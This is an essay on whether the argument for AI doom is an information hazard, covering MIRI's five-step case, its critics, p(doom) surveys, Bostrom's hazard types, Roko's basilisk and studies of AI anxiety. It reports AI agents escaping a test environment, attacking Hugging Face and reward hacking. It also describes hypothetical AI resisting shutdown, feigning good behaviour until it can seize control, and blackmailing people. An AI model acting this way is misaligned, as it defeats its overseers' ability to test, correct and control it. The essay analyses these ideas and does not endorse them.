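# Arguments for AI Doom as an Information Hazard, and Whether People Avoid Them Because of How Others React

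## The argument for AI doom and how it reached the public

AI doom is the outcome in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The doom argument is that this outcome is likely unless AI development changes course. For years the argument circulated mainly on internet forums, but in September 2026 it reached the headlines and cable news.

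Suppose a woman has never read the argument for AI doom, but two clever friends of hers have. Both tell her that the world will probably end within her lifetime. One has stopped paying into a pension, and the other talks of little else and sleeps badly. Neither seems better off for having read the argument. She has a link to it and wonders whether to open it.

Not all believers suffer this way. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* quotes one who worries little about multiple sclerosis because the robots will probably come first, and reports others who felt they had been coping with the certainty of death all along. But the woman has only her friends to judge by, and there is a respectable defence of her reluctance. *i don't want to talk about ai*, a post shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for people to think clearly about a topic, "all of the potential outcomes have to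 be okay", and that otherwise they rationalise their way to the answer they wanted.

### The argument in five steps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has worked on the subject for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the case at moderate length. Its argument has five main steps.

1. AI development will not stop at the human level. Once a computer can do a task at all, it usually goes on to do it far better than people. The Go program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing of the game to beating any human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AI that helps with AI research would speed up its own improvement. The likely result is superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, science and warfare included.

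2. A superintelligence will pursue goals. MIRI means only that the system keeps changing the world in ways that yield a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has desires or feelings. The chess program Stockfish does this on the board: if an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another. Long projects in an unpredictable world demand the same persistence, and companies are trying to build systems that can carry out such projects.

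3. Training does not reliably set which goals the system pursues. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, and nobody can yet read the system's goals off those numbers. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction alone, yet it produced creatures with a taste for sugar, which tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI might likewise acquire a stand-in for the intended goal, and the difference might show only once the system is powerful. Researchers call the task of getting the intended goals into a system alignment.

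4. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to prevent its own shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence: in the definition that *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* quotes, sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. A machine whose task is to push a ball up a hill cannot finish if someone switches it off, so staying on serves the task without any survival instinct. Humans depend on air, water and land that would also serve other ends, and humans could build a rival machine. On this account they die much as crabgrass dies on a construction site, without any malice on the builders' part.

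5. There is no second try. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it. But tests on a system that cannot seize control show little about how it would act if it could, since behaving well until the opportunity comes is an obvious strategy. The first failure of a system that can seize control might also be the last. Alignment therefore has to work on what MIRI calls the "first critical try".

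If all five steps hold, anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will probably kill everyone, so MIRI asks for a worldwide halt. The reasoning has admirers and critics outside MIRI. In their review *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) present the middle steps as the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and stress that they hold only under certain assumptions. Most of the dispute is about steps three and five.

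### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack both in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They criticize the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make much the same case as MIRI's essay.

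Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes predictions about future superintelligence but none that anyone could test on earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would justify suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be generous or she might be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

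They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child whose whole culture condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too. They also dispute the claim that humanity gets only a single try, because there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through this range too, and that people will be able to watch and correct them on the way, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

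Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were not persuaded. One objected that a structural argument about machines nobody has built cannot depend on a demonstration, and that when researchers produce dangerous behaviour in the laboratory, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. Another thought the talk of "alien" goals was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

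The charge of unfalsifiability seems about half right. Steps two to four do have consequences that can be observed in weaker systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. The agents persisted towards a goal by means nobody intended, much as one would expect from steps two and four. They were also reward hacking, or gaming a test or training signal, which Barnett and colleagues list among the plausible risks, and people noticed and survived to make corrections. But no observation made before a takeover can show that the takeover would have succeeded, as step five claims. A newcomer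 who cannot settle the question by experiment will be tempted to look instead at who believes the argument and what has happened to them, which for the woman with the link means her two friends.

### How far the estimates differ

People who discuss the subject often state their p(doom), a half-joking name for their subjective probability of AI doom. The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).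 The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When the survey team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. These figures call for some caution because only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, and the answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had already criticized how the 2023 round framed the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. Even a perfect sample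 would yield opinions about an unprecedented event, which can't be checked against past cases.

Smaller polls since then show a similar spread of opinion. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about doom before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, in Gothenburg, put the probability at 60–80%, while others called the risk low or declined to guess, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

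Yudkowsky and Soares think AI doom is far more likely than the typical researcher does. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate as over 95% and that of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as under 0.01%. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) notes that LeCun thinks centralised control of AI is the greater danger.

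These estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. MIRI's figure assumes that governments fail to act, while respondents to the AI Impacts question have to guess what governments will do. Estimates also differ in whether they include disempowerment as well as extinction, and in whether they cover a set period, such as a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has at various times given 10% within twenty years and more than 50% with no date. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

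The rest of the spread is real disagreement, and the shape of the argument magnifies it. Take the five steps, and let each have some probability given the ones before it. At 98% apiece the chain comes out at about 90%. At 63% apiece it comes out at about 10%. A reader who finds every step more likely than not can therefore end up near the median researcher, and it takes near-certainty at every link to end up near MIRI. (The sum leaves out other roads to the same outcome, and MIRI believes that there are many.)

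The risk estimate a person hears also depends on where she hears the argument. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to self-selection, since worried people go to such events. Someone with friends in such circles will tend to overestimate how many informed people share those friends' view.

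### From forums to headlines

Yudkowsky and Soares were making versions of the argument well before the language-model chatbots now used to illustrate it existed. Contributors to forums such as LessWrong did much of the work of refining it, setting it out in numbered premises and criticizing each other's wording.

The argument first reached a wide public in 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in favour of air strikes on data centres that broke agreed limits. That year the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction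 Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was kept short to help. Because it is so short, it leaves out the reasoning and gives no probability, so someone with a p(doom) of 2% could sign it as readily as someone at 90%, and a reader could learn the conclusion without seeing the argument.

Interest then faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalls people turning to AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. MIRI posted its essay on LessWrong in August 2025, a month before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared. The book brought the whole argument to general readers, largely through parables and a long story about a fictional AI called Sable. It claims that present training methods will produce machines with preferences that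 nobody can predict and almost certainly nobody would want. Once such machines are more powerful than people, the book argues, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

The heads of AI companies had warned of catastrophe before 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects remarks by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, including Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, current employees of AI companies gave warnings too. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times'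 *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman agreed.

The non-profit Palisade Research then released interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called his own figure absurdly high. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews show that some people inside the companies hold such views, but not how common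 those views are.

By then the conclusion, at least, had spread widely. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that in a poll of 2,100 American adults that Politico commissioned in mid-September, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% thought it almost certain. It is unknown how many of them could have named any of the five steps.

### Two questions

The woman with the link faces two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether spreading the argument does harm, even if it is true. People who think it does call the argument an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. They fear that the argument drives some people to despair or drastic acts and tempts others to build the technology it warns about.

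The other question is whether people like her stay away because of how believers react, or for more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time or a settled view that the whole thing is science fiction. This is separate from whether the argument does harm. Newcomers might avoid a harmless argument if its best-known adherents look miserable, and a harmful one might still attract many people. Answering either question wouldn't show her whether the argument is sound. Her friends' misery is some evidence of what believing it does to people, but almost none about whether training sets a machine's goals.

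## What kind of information hazard a doom argument could be

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or possible spread of "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The information therefore has to be true, and spreading it has to carry a risk of harm.

Bostrom left falsehoods out because the ways they harm people are mostly obvious. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe will take it. He wanted to catalogue the less obvious ways people can be harmed by learning something true. He did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

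The second condition is easy to meet. *What are information hazards?*, an explainer from the existential-risk research group Convergence Analysis, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology creates a hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The harm also doesn't have to outweigh the good. A cancer diagnosis is an information hazard to the patient, but the doctor should usually deliver it anyway. So even if the doom argument met both conditions, it wouldn't follow that anyone should keep quiet about it. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it.

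### Which of Bostrom's types fit

Bostrom lists more than thirty types of hazard, and most have nothing to do with AI doom. The most obvious one that does is the psychological reaction hazard, in which learning something makes a person sad, frightened or otherwise mentally worse off. When the cause is simply bad news, he calls it a disappointment hazard. His example is a mother on her deathbed whose only son has died in a distant war. She will spend her last days in agony if the letter arrives quickly, but die in peace if the post is slow. The woman with the unopened link hopes her bad news will be delayed too. The doom argument could clearly cause such distress, though how often it does is an empirical question.

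The comparison is imperfect because the son is already dead and his mother can do nothing for him, whereas people could still prevent AI doom by changing course. That is a reason to want to hear the argument. On the other hand, Bostrom observes that with some disappointments, the person is bound to hear the news sooner or later, and this might not be true of AI doom. If a superintelligence killed everyone quickly, people who had never read the argument might have a few minutes of distress, or none, instead of years.

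Even if the woman read the argument calmly, she might still lose something. Bostrom describes a belief-constituted value hazard, in which part of a person's well-being consists in what she knows or attends to, so new knowledge changes it directly, whatever she feels. His lightest example is that the less we know about our friends' bowels and our parents' sex lives, the better. In the case of AI, a teacher might value seeing her pupils as people with seventy years ahead of them, and the doom argument could take that away even if it didn't distress her. But the same notion can favour knowledge. On some moral theories, ignorance of important facts about what one cares for most makes a life worse, however pleasant it is. If such a theory is right, the dying mother may be better off with the letter, and the teacher with the argument.

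Other hazards affect people besides the reader. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed plan. For example, a well-prepared developer may need no more guidance than the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb. In the doom argument, the corresponding idea is the first step, that machines can become better than people at everything, including war. A reader who accepted that step but rejected the others would have learned that such machines could be a very attractive weapon.

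By now, though, anyone able to build such a system has heard the idea, and what remains is mostly an attention hazard, where drawing attention to public information makes someone more likely to act on it. Someone who wants to do damage has countless methods to choose from, and if experts constantly discuss defenses against viruses, they signal to him that viruses are more promising than explosives. In the same way, repeated warnings that a superintelligence could overpower every army might interest a general in having one. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that discussing an idea can do no further harm once it is public. Whether warnings about AI have drawn people into building it is another empirical question.

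An ideological hazard arises when true information combines with a false belief, or with half-knowledge, and leads someone astray. Bostrom imagines a man called Bob who does whatever his scripture commands but does not know that it commands him to drink sea water. If someone truthfully tells him about that verse, he will drink sea water and become ill. Similarly, a reader might already think that any act is permissible if it might save humanity. Even a sound doom argument could lead him to attack a laboratory if he also wrongly believed that the attack would stop AI development. Bostrom suggests that the best response to some hazards of this kind is more information, which for Bob would include how the salt in sea water affects his kidneys.

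In an information system hazard, a computer or network behaves badly because of what someone has fed into it, as when a worm or a Trojan horse gets into an office's computers. Companies train language models on vast amounts of public text, some of which predicts that AI will deceive and overpower people, and one worry is that the models will learn to behave that way. *Self-censoring on AI x-risk discussions?* asks how far to hold back arguments for a higher p(doom), given that AI can read the conversation. Bostrom classes AI doom itself as an "artificial intelligence hazard", where the danger comes from the program's intelligence and not from any text it took in.

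He also thought that studying existential risk might do more harm than good, because anyone with a good idea will be tempted to share it, though he said that one likes to believe the opposite.

### An argument is not a fact

The discussion so far has assumed that the doom argument is true, but an argument isn't true in the way that a report of a death in battle is. Philosophers call an argument sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The doom argument's conclusion is also about what is likely, so if humanity built superintelligence and survived, that would not show that the argument had been unsound, just as surviving Russian roulette does not show that the revolver was empty.

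People disagree about whether a doom argument is sound, and often about why anyone believes it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of the reasoning behind disagreements about AI risk, records six speakers who think complacency and denial are delaying safety work. Two others hold that culture and fiction have conditioned the public to fear AI, and another attributes talk of extinction to male status anxiety. The first six would see a warning about AI as an unwelcome truth, while the other three would see much of the fear as a mistake with a psychological explanation.

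A careful speaker might want to find out whether AI will cause extinction before deciding whether to spread the argument. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), which takes no side on that question, explains why this is hard. People should not test the hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence usually requires someone to build powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. The speaker therefore has to choose without knowing which of the four situations she is in.

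| | Spreading it risks harm | Spreading it risks no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The argument is sound** | An information hazard in Bostrom's sense | Useful knowledge |
| **The argument is unsound** | A harmful error, but no information hazard | A harmless error |

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so an unsound argument for doom would not qualify, even if someone believed it and spent a year in dread. That person would still be harmed, just as a patient can suffer as much over a mistaken diagnosis as over a correct one. The remedy for a false belief is different, though, because the person needs to learn what is wrong with the argument, as the patient needs to learn that the diagnosis was mistaken.

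A critic who thinks the doom argument is nonsense should therefore call it false and upsetting, and refute it, rather than call it an information hazard, because using Bostrom's term strictly concedes that the argument is sound. Many people who use the term on forums, or shorten it to "infohazard", probably don't intend that concession and mean only that the argument upsets people.

A report that someone holds a false belief can itself be true, and so meet Bostrom's truth condition. The command in Bob's scripture to drink sea water is a bad one, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and for Bostrom that is enough. Similarly, about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put the risk of AI doom at 10% or more. That report is true whether or not the researchers are right, and it could keep someone awake. If every such report counts, the truth condition excludes very little,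 since almost any falsehood can be restated as the true statement that somebody believes it. It seems better to treat the argument and the news of who believes it as two pieces of information, each with its own effects. The woman with the link has heard a good deal from her friends about who believes the argument, but she hasn't heard the argument itself.

### What an unsure speaker should weigh

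Most people who might pass the argument on think it neither certainly sound nor certainly unsound. Their problem can be put roughly in symbols. Let *p* be the speaker's probability that the argument is sound. Let *D* be the distress it causes, which comes either way, since a person who believes a false argument suffers as much as one who believes a true one. Let *B* be the benefit of the warning if the argument is sound, because hearers may then support better policies or change their own plans. Let *A* be the harm done if the argument is sound and the warning attracts people to build the technology. Both *B* and *A* largely disappear if the argument is unsound, because there is then much less to prevent and much less danger in building. Sharing does more good than harm if

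*p* × (*B* − *A*) > *D*.

If a speaker gives the argument a 10% chance of being sound and thinks nobody will be tempted to build anything, so that *A* is zero, the warning has to be worth more than ten times the distress it causes. If she gives it a 90% chance, the warning need only be worth slightly more than the distress.

But if *A* is larger than *B*, no value of *p* makes sharing worthwhile, and a speaker who is more confident in the argument has more reason to keep quiet. This is why sceptics and believers may both want silence. A sceptic may think people are making themselves miserable over nothing, while a convinced believer may think the argument encourages people to join AI companies.

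The formula is crude because it omits some effects of unsound arguments, which might still prompt useful precautions or might lead to bad laws and wasted careers. *B* is also easy to overestimate because everyone's life is at stake. It should measure only the difference that one more warning makes, which may be close to nothing now that the subject is on cable news. The warning still distresses the person who hears it as much as before.

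### Exfohazards and other neighbours

"Cognitohazard" and "memetic hazard" usually mean an idea that harms whoever takes it in, and they can cover falsehoods. An unsound doom argument that ruins someone's sleep would fit either term, but not Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. Usage isn't settled, though, and some writers would prefer to keep "memetic hazard" for ideas, true or false, that change and become catchier as people repeat them. For true information that harms the person who knows it, Convergence Analysis favours "knowledge hazard" or "direct information hazard", and complains that people misuse the broader term "information hazard" as if it meant only this.

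Research on language models uses the term "information hazard" in its own way. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) adopts Bostrom's definition and applies it to sensitive facts that a model leaks or infers, such as a trade secret or someone's diagnosis. This use doesn't cover a chatbot explaining the doom argument to a user, since the chatbot wouldn't be leaking anything.

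The most important information hazard term in AI circles is "exfohazard", which means information that is harmless to the person who has it but dangerous once it is widely known. The standard example is an insight that makes AI systems more capable. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train a powerful model isn't harmed by knowing it, but if she publishes it, every company can use it.

People who worry about this want researchers to keep such insights private, and the strictest would share nearly all ideas about AI only among trusted alignment researchers. They reason that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, so a published insight will usually help the builders more, even if its author meant to help alignment. Some organisations have adopted formal rules. The AI company Conjecture has an *Information Hazard Policy* under which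 employees working on a secret project may generally tell colleagues only that they are doing so. The policy also covers some ideas that are dangerous mainly because they attract attention.

Secrecy is harder when researchers disagree about what is dangerous. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that a researcher who hears a claim from a colleague should not pass it on if the colleague thinks it hazardous, even if she finds it preposterous. The reasoning is that somebody's picture of the danger is roughly right, but nobody knows whose, and it will look unconvincing to nearly everyone else. She may still speak freely about anything she already knew or later found out for herself. Without this exception, a stranger could stop her from ever mentioning birds by declaring the subject hazardous. One commenter thought the policy terrible even with the exception.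 If Alice describes her own research to a colleague, and Bob, who is uninvolved, considers it hazardous, the colleague apparently has to keep quiet. The commenter would rather use his own judgement and count Bob's worry as one consideration.

The doom argument is a poor candidate for this sort of secrecy. It doesn't explain how to train anything, and it has been in print for years, so nearly everyone who might discuss it comes under the exception for birds. A person can consistently want to keep capability insights secret and publicize the doom argument widely. At most, the two share an attention hazard, since both can make AI look more powerful and so more worth building.

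A doom argument is even less like a spoiler. When work kept Bostrom's father from watching important football matches, he would plan to watch the repeat, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, could never resist dropping hints. The hints did harm because the result was already fixed and the father's enjoyment depended on not knowing it. People who spread the doom argument generally do so because they think the outcome is still undecided.

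### Roko's basilisk

The best-known attempt to suppress an argument about AI as an information hazard involved a much stranger argument than the ones for AI doom. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment that was later called a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The science-fiction writer David Langford had used the word in a 1988 story for an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article, explains the reasoning and describes the aftermath.

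Roko imagined a powerful future AI that wanted the best for humanity and so wanted to exist as soon as possible. It might have resolved in advance to punish everyone who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of the punishment would make people give more.

Once the AI exists, it would seem to gain nothing by punishing anyone, because punishment cannot change the past. Roko drew on unorthodox theories of rational choice, including Yudkowsky's, in which agents may take into account that others can predict what they will do. If Alice knows today exactly how a later agent, Bob, will behave, then Bob's readiness to punish her can influence her before he exists. Only people who had thought about the AI could predict its behavior, so it would have reason to single them out. On this reasoning, reading the post put the reader in danger. Roko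 offered the argument as a reason not to build that kind of AI.

Other users mostly rejected the argument. An AI that wanted to frighten people would do best to let them believe the threat and then not bother carrying it out. The argument also requires people to know in detail how the AI works, and nobody knows that about a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that no one on Earth, himself included, could be blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

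In 2010, however, he called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He said at the time that he did not want to give people "horrible nightmares", which, according to Roko, one person at MIRI (then SIAI) was already having. He also did not want anyone to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give the blackmailers a motive. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's version, but feared that some variant of it might work. Since nobody stood to gain from reading about it, he considered the probability that it was true "irrelevant". In the terms used above, *B* was zero, so no value of *p* could justify sharing it.

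That reasoning is fine, but it leaves out the ban's effects. Outside websites took up the forbidden topic. RationalWiki, which often criticizes LessWrong, assumed that the forum's users believed the argument, and while the ban lasted, they could not easily say on the forum that they didn't. According to *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), RationalWiki ranked so high on Google that every journalist who wrote about LessWrong found the story and repeated it. In 2014, Slate called the argument "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

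The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* has since used the episode against the ordinary doom argument as well. It tries to discredit *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by noting that the basilisk came from Yudkowsky's website. The basilisk's origin has no bearing on any of the five steps, and Yudkowsky himself deleted the basilisk post.

Bostrom's paper, published the year after the deletion, warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Such cases are a biased sample because successful suppression goes unnoticed, and *Roko's basilisk* cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident. Still, anyone who tried to suppress the doom argument now would be dealing with an idea far more famous than Roko's post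 was in 2010.

If Roko's critics are right, the basilisk was an unsound argument that gave somebody nightmares, not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. The ordinary doom argument might be unsound too, but a superintelligence that took over for the reasons MIRI describes would kill people whether or not they had heard the argument. The woman who doesn't open her link may spare herself some dread, but she is no safer from a takeover, whereas not reading Roko's post would have protected people if he had been right.

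## Whether believing the argument harms the believer

The doom argument is a psychological reaction hazard if believing it leaves people worse off. This requires four things to be true: people who accept the argument become distressed, the argument causes their distress, the distress lasts, and no benefit of the belief outweighs it. A bad exam result usually meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the distress fades.

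### How distressed believers are

Nobody seems to have run the ideal study, which would follow people from before they met the argument until well after they had accepted or rejected it. Researchers have instead measured "AI anxiety", which mostly covers other fears. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports on a questionnaire that 3,270 adults in Germany completed in January 2025. The average score was 69.6, out of a possible range of 21 to 147. But the scale measures fear of the changes that AI brings to a person's own life, so a translator who expects to lose her work could score high without ever having thought about extinction.

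For *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) asked 1,151 adults 63 questions in 2024, including three about "cybernetic revolt", in which AI systems act on their own and come to dominate people. The answers to those three were correlated, and they differed enough from the answers about losing a job to count as a separate fear. But suspicion of surveillance and misuse, along with a sense that society overlooks AI's risks, best predicted a person's general unease about AI. Even the questions about revolt can't identify people who accept the doom argument, because a fear of robot rebellion can also come from films.

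Psychiatrists also have little evidence. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) reviews the literature and lists five kinds of AI anxiety. One is catastrophic anxiety about the future, and the others are worries about keeping up, losing one's job, losing control to opaque systems, and the line between humans and machines. Jo treats AI anxiety as a stress that can make existing problems worse, not as a diagnosis, and considers the evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms limited. In one study Jo cites, of 217 Romanian adults, technology-related stress accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms, but such stress is very different from fear of extinction.

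People who work on AI safety are closer to a sample of believers, though many of them put the risk far below MIRI's figure. Spencer Greenberg, who runs psychological studies, described a survey of them on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The median respondent reported six psychological problems. Difficulty switching off from work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome at 60% and burnout at 59%, while 54% reported anxiety or worry and 29% reported hopelessness or depression. Few appeared to have a clinical disorder, and most were still functioning but found it hard to rest.

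Most of these complaints could come from any demanding job. Surveys of early-career academics, who have no special reason to fear human extinction, found that 42% had frequent imposter feelings and 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder, though the questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Many people in AI safety live from one short fellowship or grant to the next, much as junior academics do. This weakens the argument, made by some in the field, that their distress must come from the subject because AI safety is well funded, while academics face poor pay and scarce jobs. Fear of death, which troubled 22% of Greenberg's respondents, is probably the clearest sign that the subject itself causes distress, because it is hard to attribute to the job market.

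In the autumn of 2026, several American therapists told journalists that their clients were talking about AI in sessions. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quotes Candice Thompson, who works in Silicon Valley, as saying she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* reports that another therapist, Rachel Wood, asked a workshop of psychologists in Oregon whether clients raised existential worries about AI, and about half said yes. The word "existential" is used broadly here. Wood's own clients often grieve over the speed of irreversible change, and many people ask what they are still good for as AI takes over human tasks. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) quotes two more therapists who see a growing number of clients anxious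 about AI, one of whom attributes much of this anxiety to uncertainty about jobs.

These reports show that some people suffer over the subject badly enough to raise it in treatment. They don't show how believers in general are doing, because people who accept the argument without distress have no reason to seek treatment over it. The reports also appeared within weeks of Coxon's resignation and the headlines about extinction, when anyone already in treatment for anxiety was likely to mention AI.

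First-person accounts are the best evidence of how the distress develops, though they are even worse evidence of how common it is. In 2023 a content writer described her case on the Effective Altruism Forum. She was worried that ChatGPT would take her job, so she began reading about it. She soon found Hinton, then Yudkowsky, and began spending every free moment looking up the p(doom) of anyone who sounded credible. Some expected everyone to die within three years, some in the late 2030s, and some saw nothing to worry about. She compared it to getting diagnoses from about thirty doctors. She found it extremely hard to motivate herself to save money or look for a job she liked.

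Another forum user had put the probability of AI doom above 50% for several years and reported no ill effects. They pointed out that old people live with the knowledge that death is near, and that people who lose their belief in heaven seem to manage. Depression is common among the terminally ill, but terminal illness also brings pain and disability, whereas someone who expects AI doom in fifteen years may be in excellent health. The user suspected that people fare worst when they believe both in doom and that this belief ruins their mental health. If so, warning people that the argument is an information hazard might make it more harmful to them.

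### Whether the argument is the cause

The content writer also said that she was prone to existential anxiety, and that over the years she had worked herself up about so many worst cases that her friends and family no longer took her seriously. Perhaps the argument mostly gave an already anxious person another thing to worry about.

In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans, most of whom disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who were lonelier, or higher in neuroticism (the tendency to feel negative emotions easily and often), took a more negative view of AI's effects. People with higher self-esteem and more social confidence took a more positive one. A single survey can't show whether the traits or the views came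 first. Neuroticism is fairly stable through adult life, so it probably came before people's opinions of chatbots. Loneliness could have come before or after, because people who talk constantly about extinction may lose friends over it.

Valentine, a longtime member of the LessWrong community, proposes a bolder theory in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He suggests that many very intelligent people carry distress from infancy, before they had concepts to describe it. On his account, they can express it only by seeing the world as horrifying and trying to get others to see it too. When several of them meet, they confirm to each other how terrible everything is. This feels a little like comfort but isn't, so they look for something worse to say. Valentine recalls that conversations among the same crowd at parties in the 2010s kept turning to infinite torture and Roko's basilisk, which suggests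 to him that their attraction to horror came before the present worry about AI.

He stresses that he isn't sure any of this is happening, and he grants that AI poses a real problem. The theory is also hard to test. He proposed that people reconsider in 2028 if the situation still felt much as it did when he wrote. Others replied that most forecasters they knew expected nothing decisive by then, so they would learn little if nothing decisive had happened.

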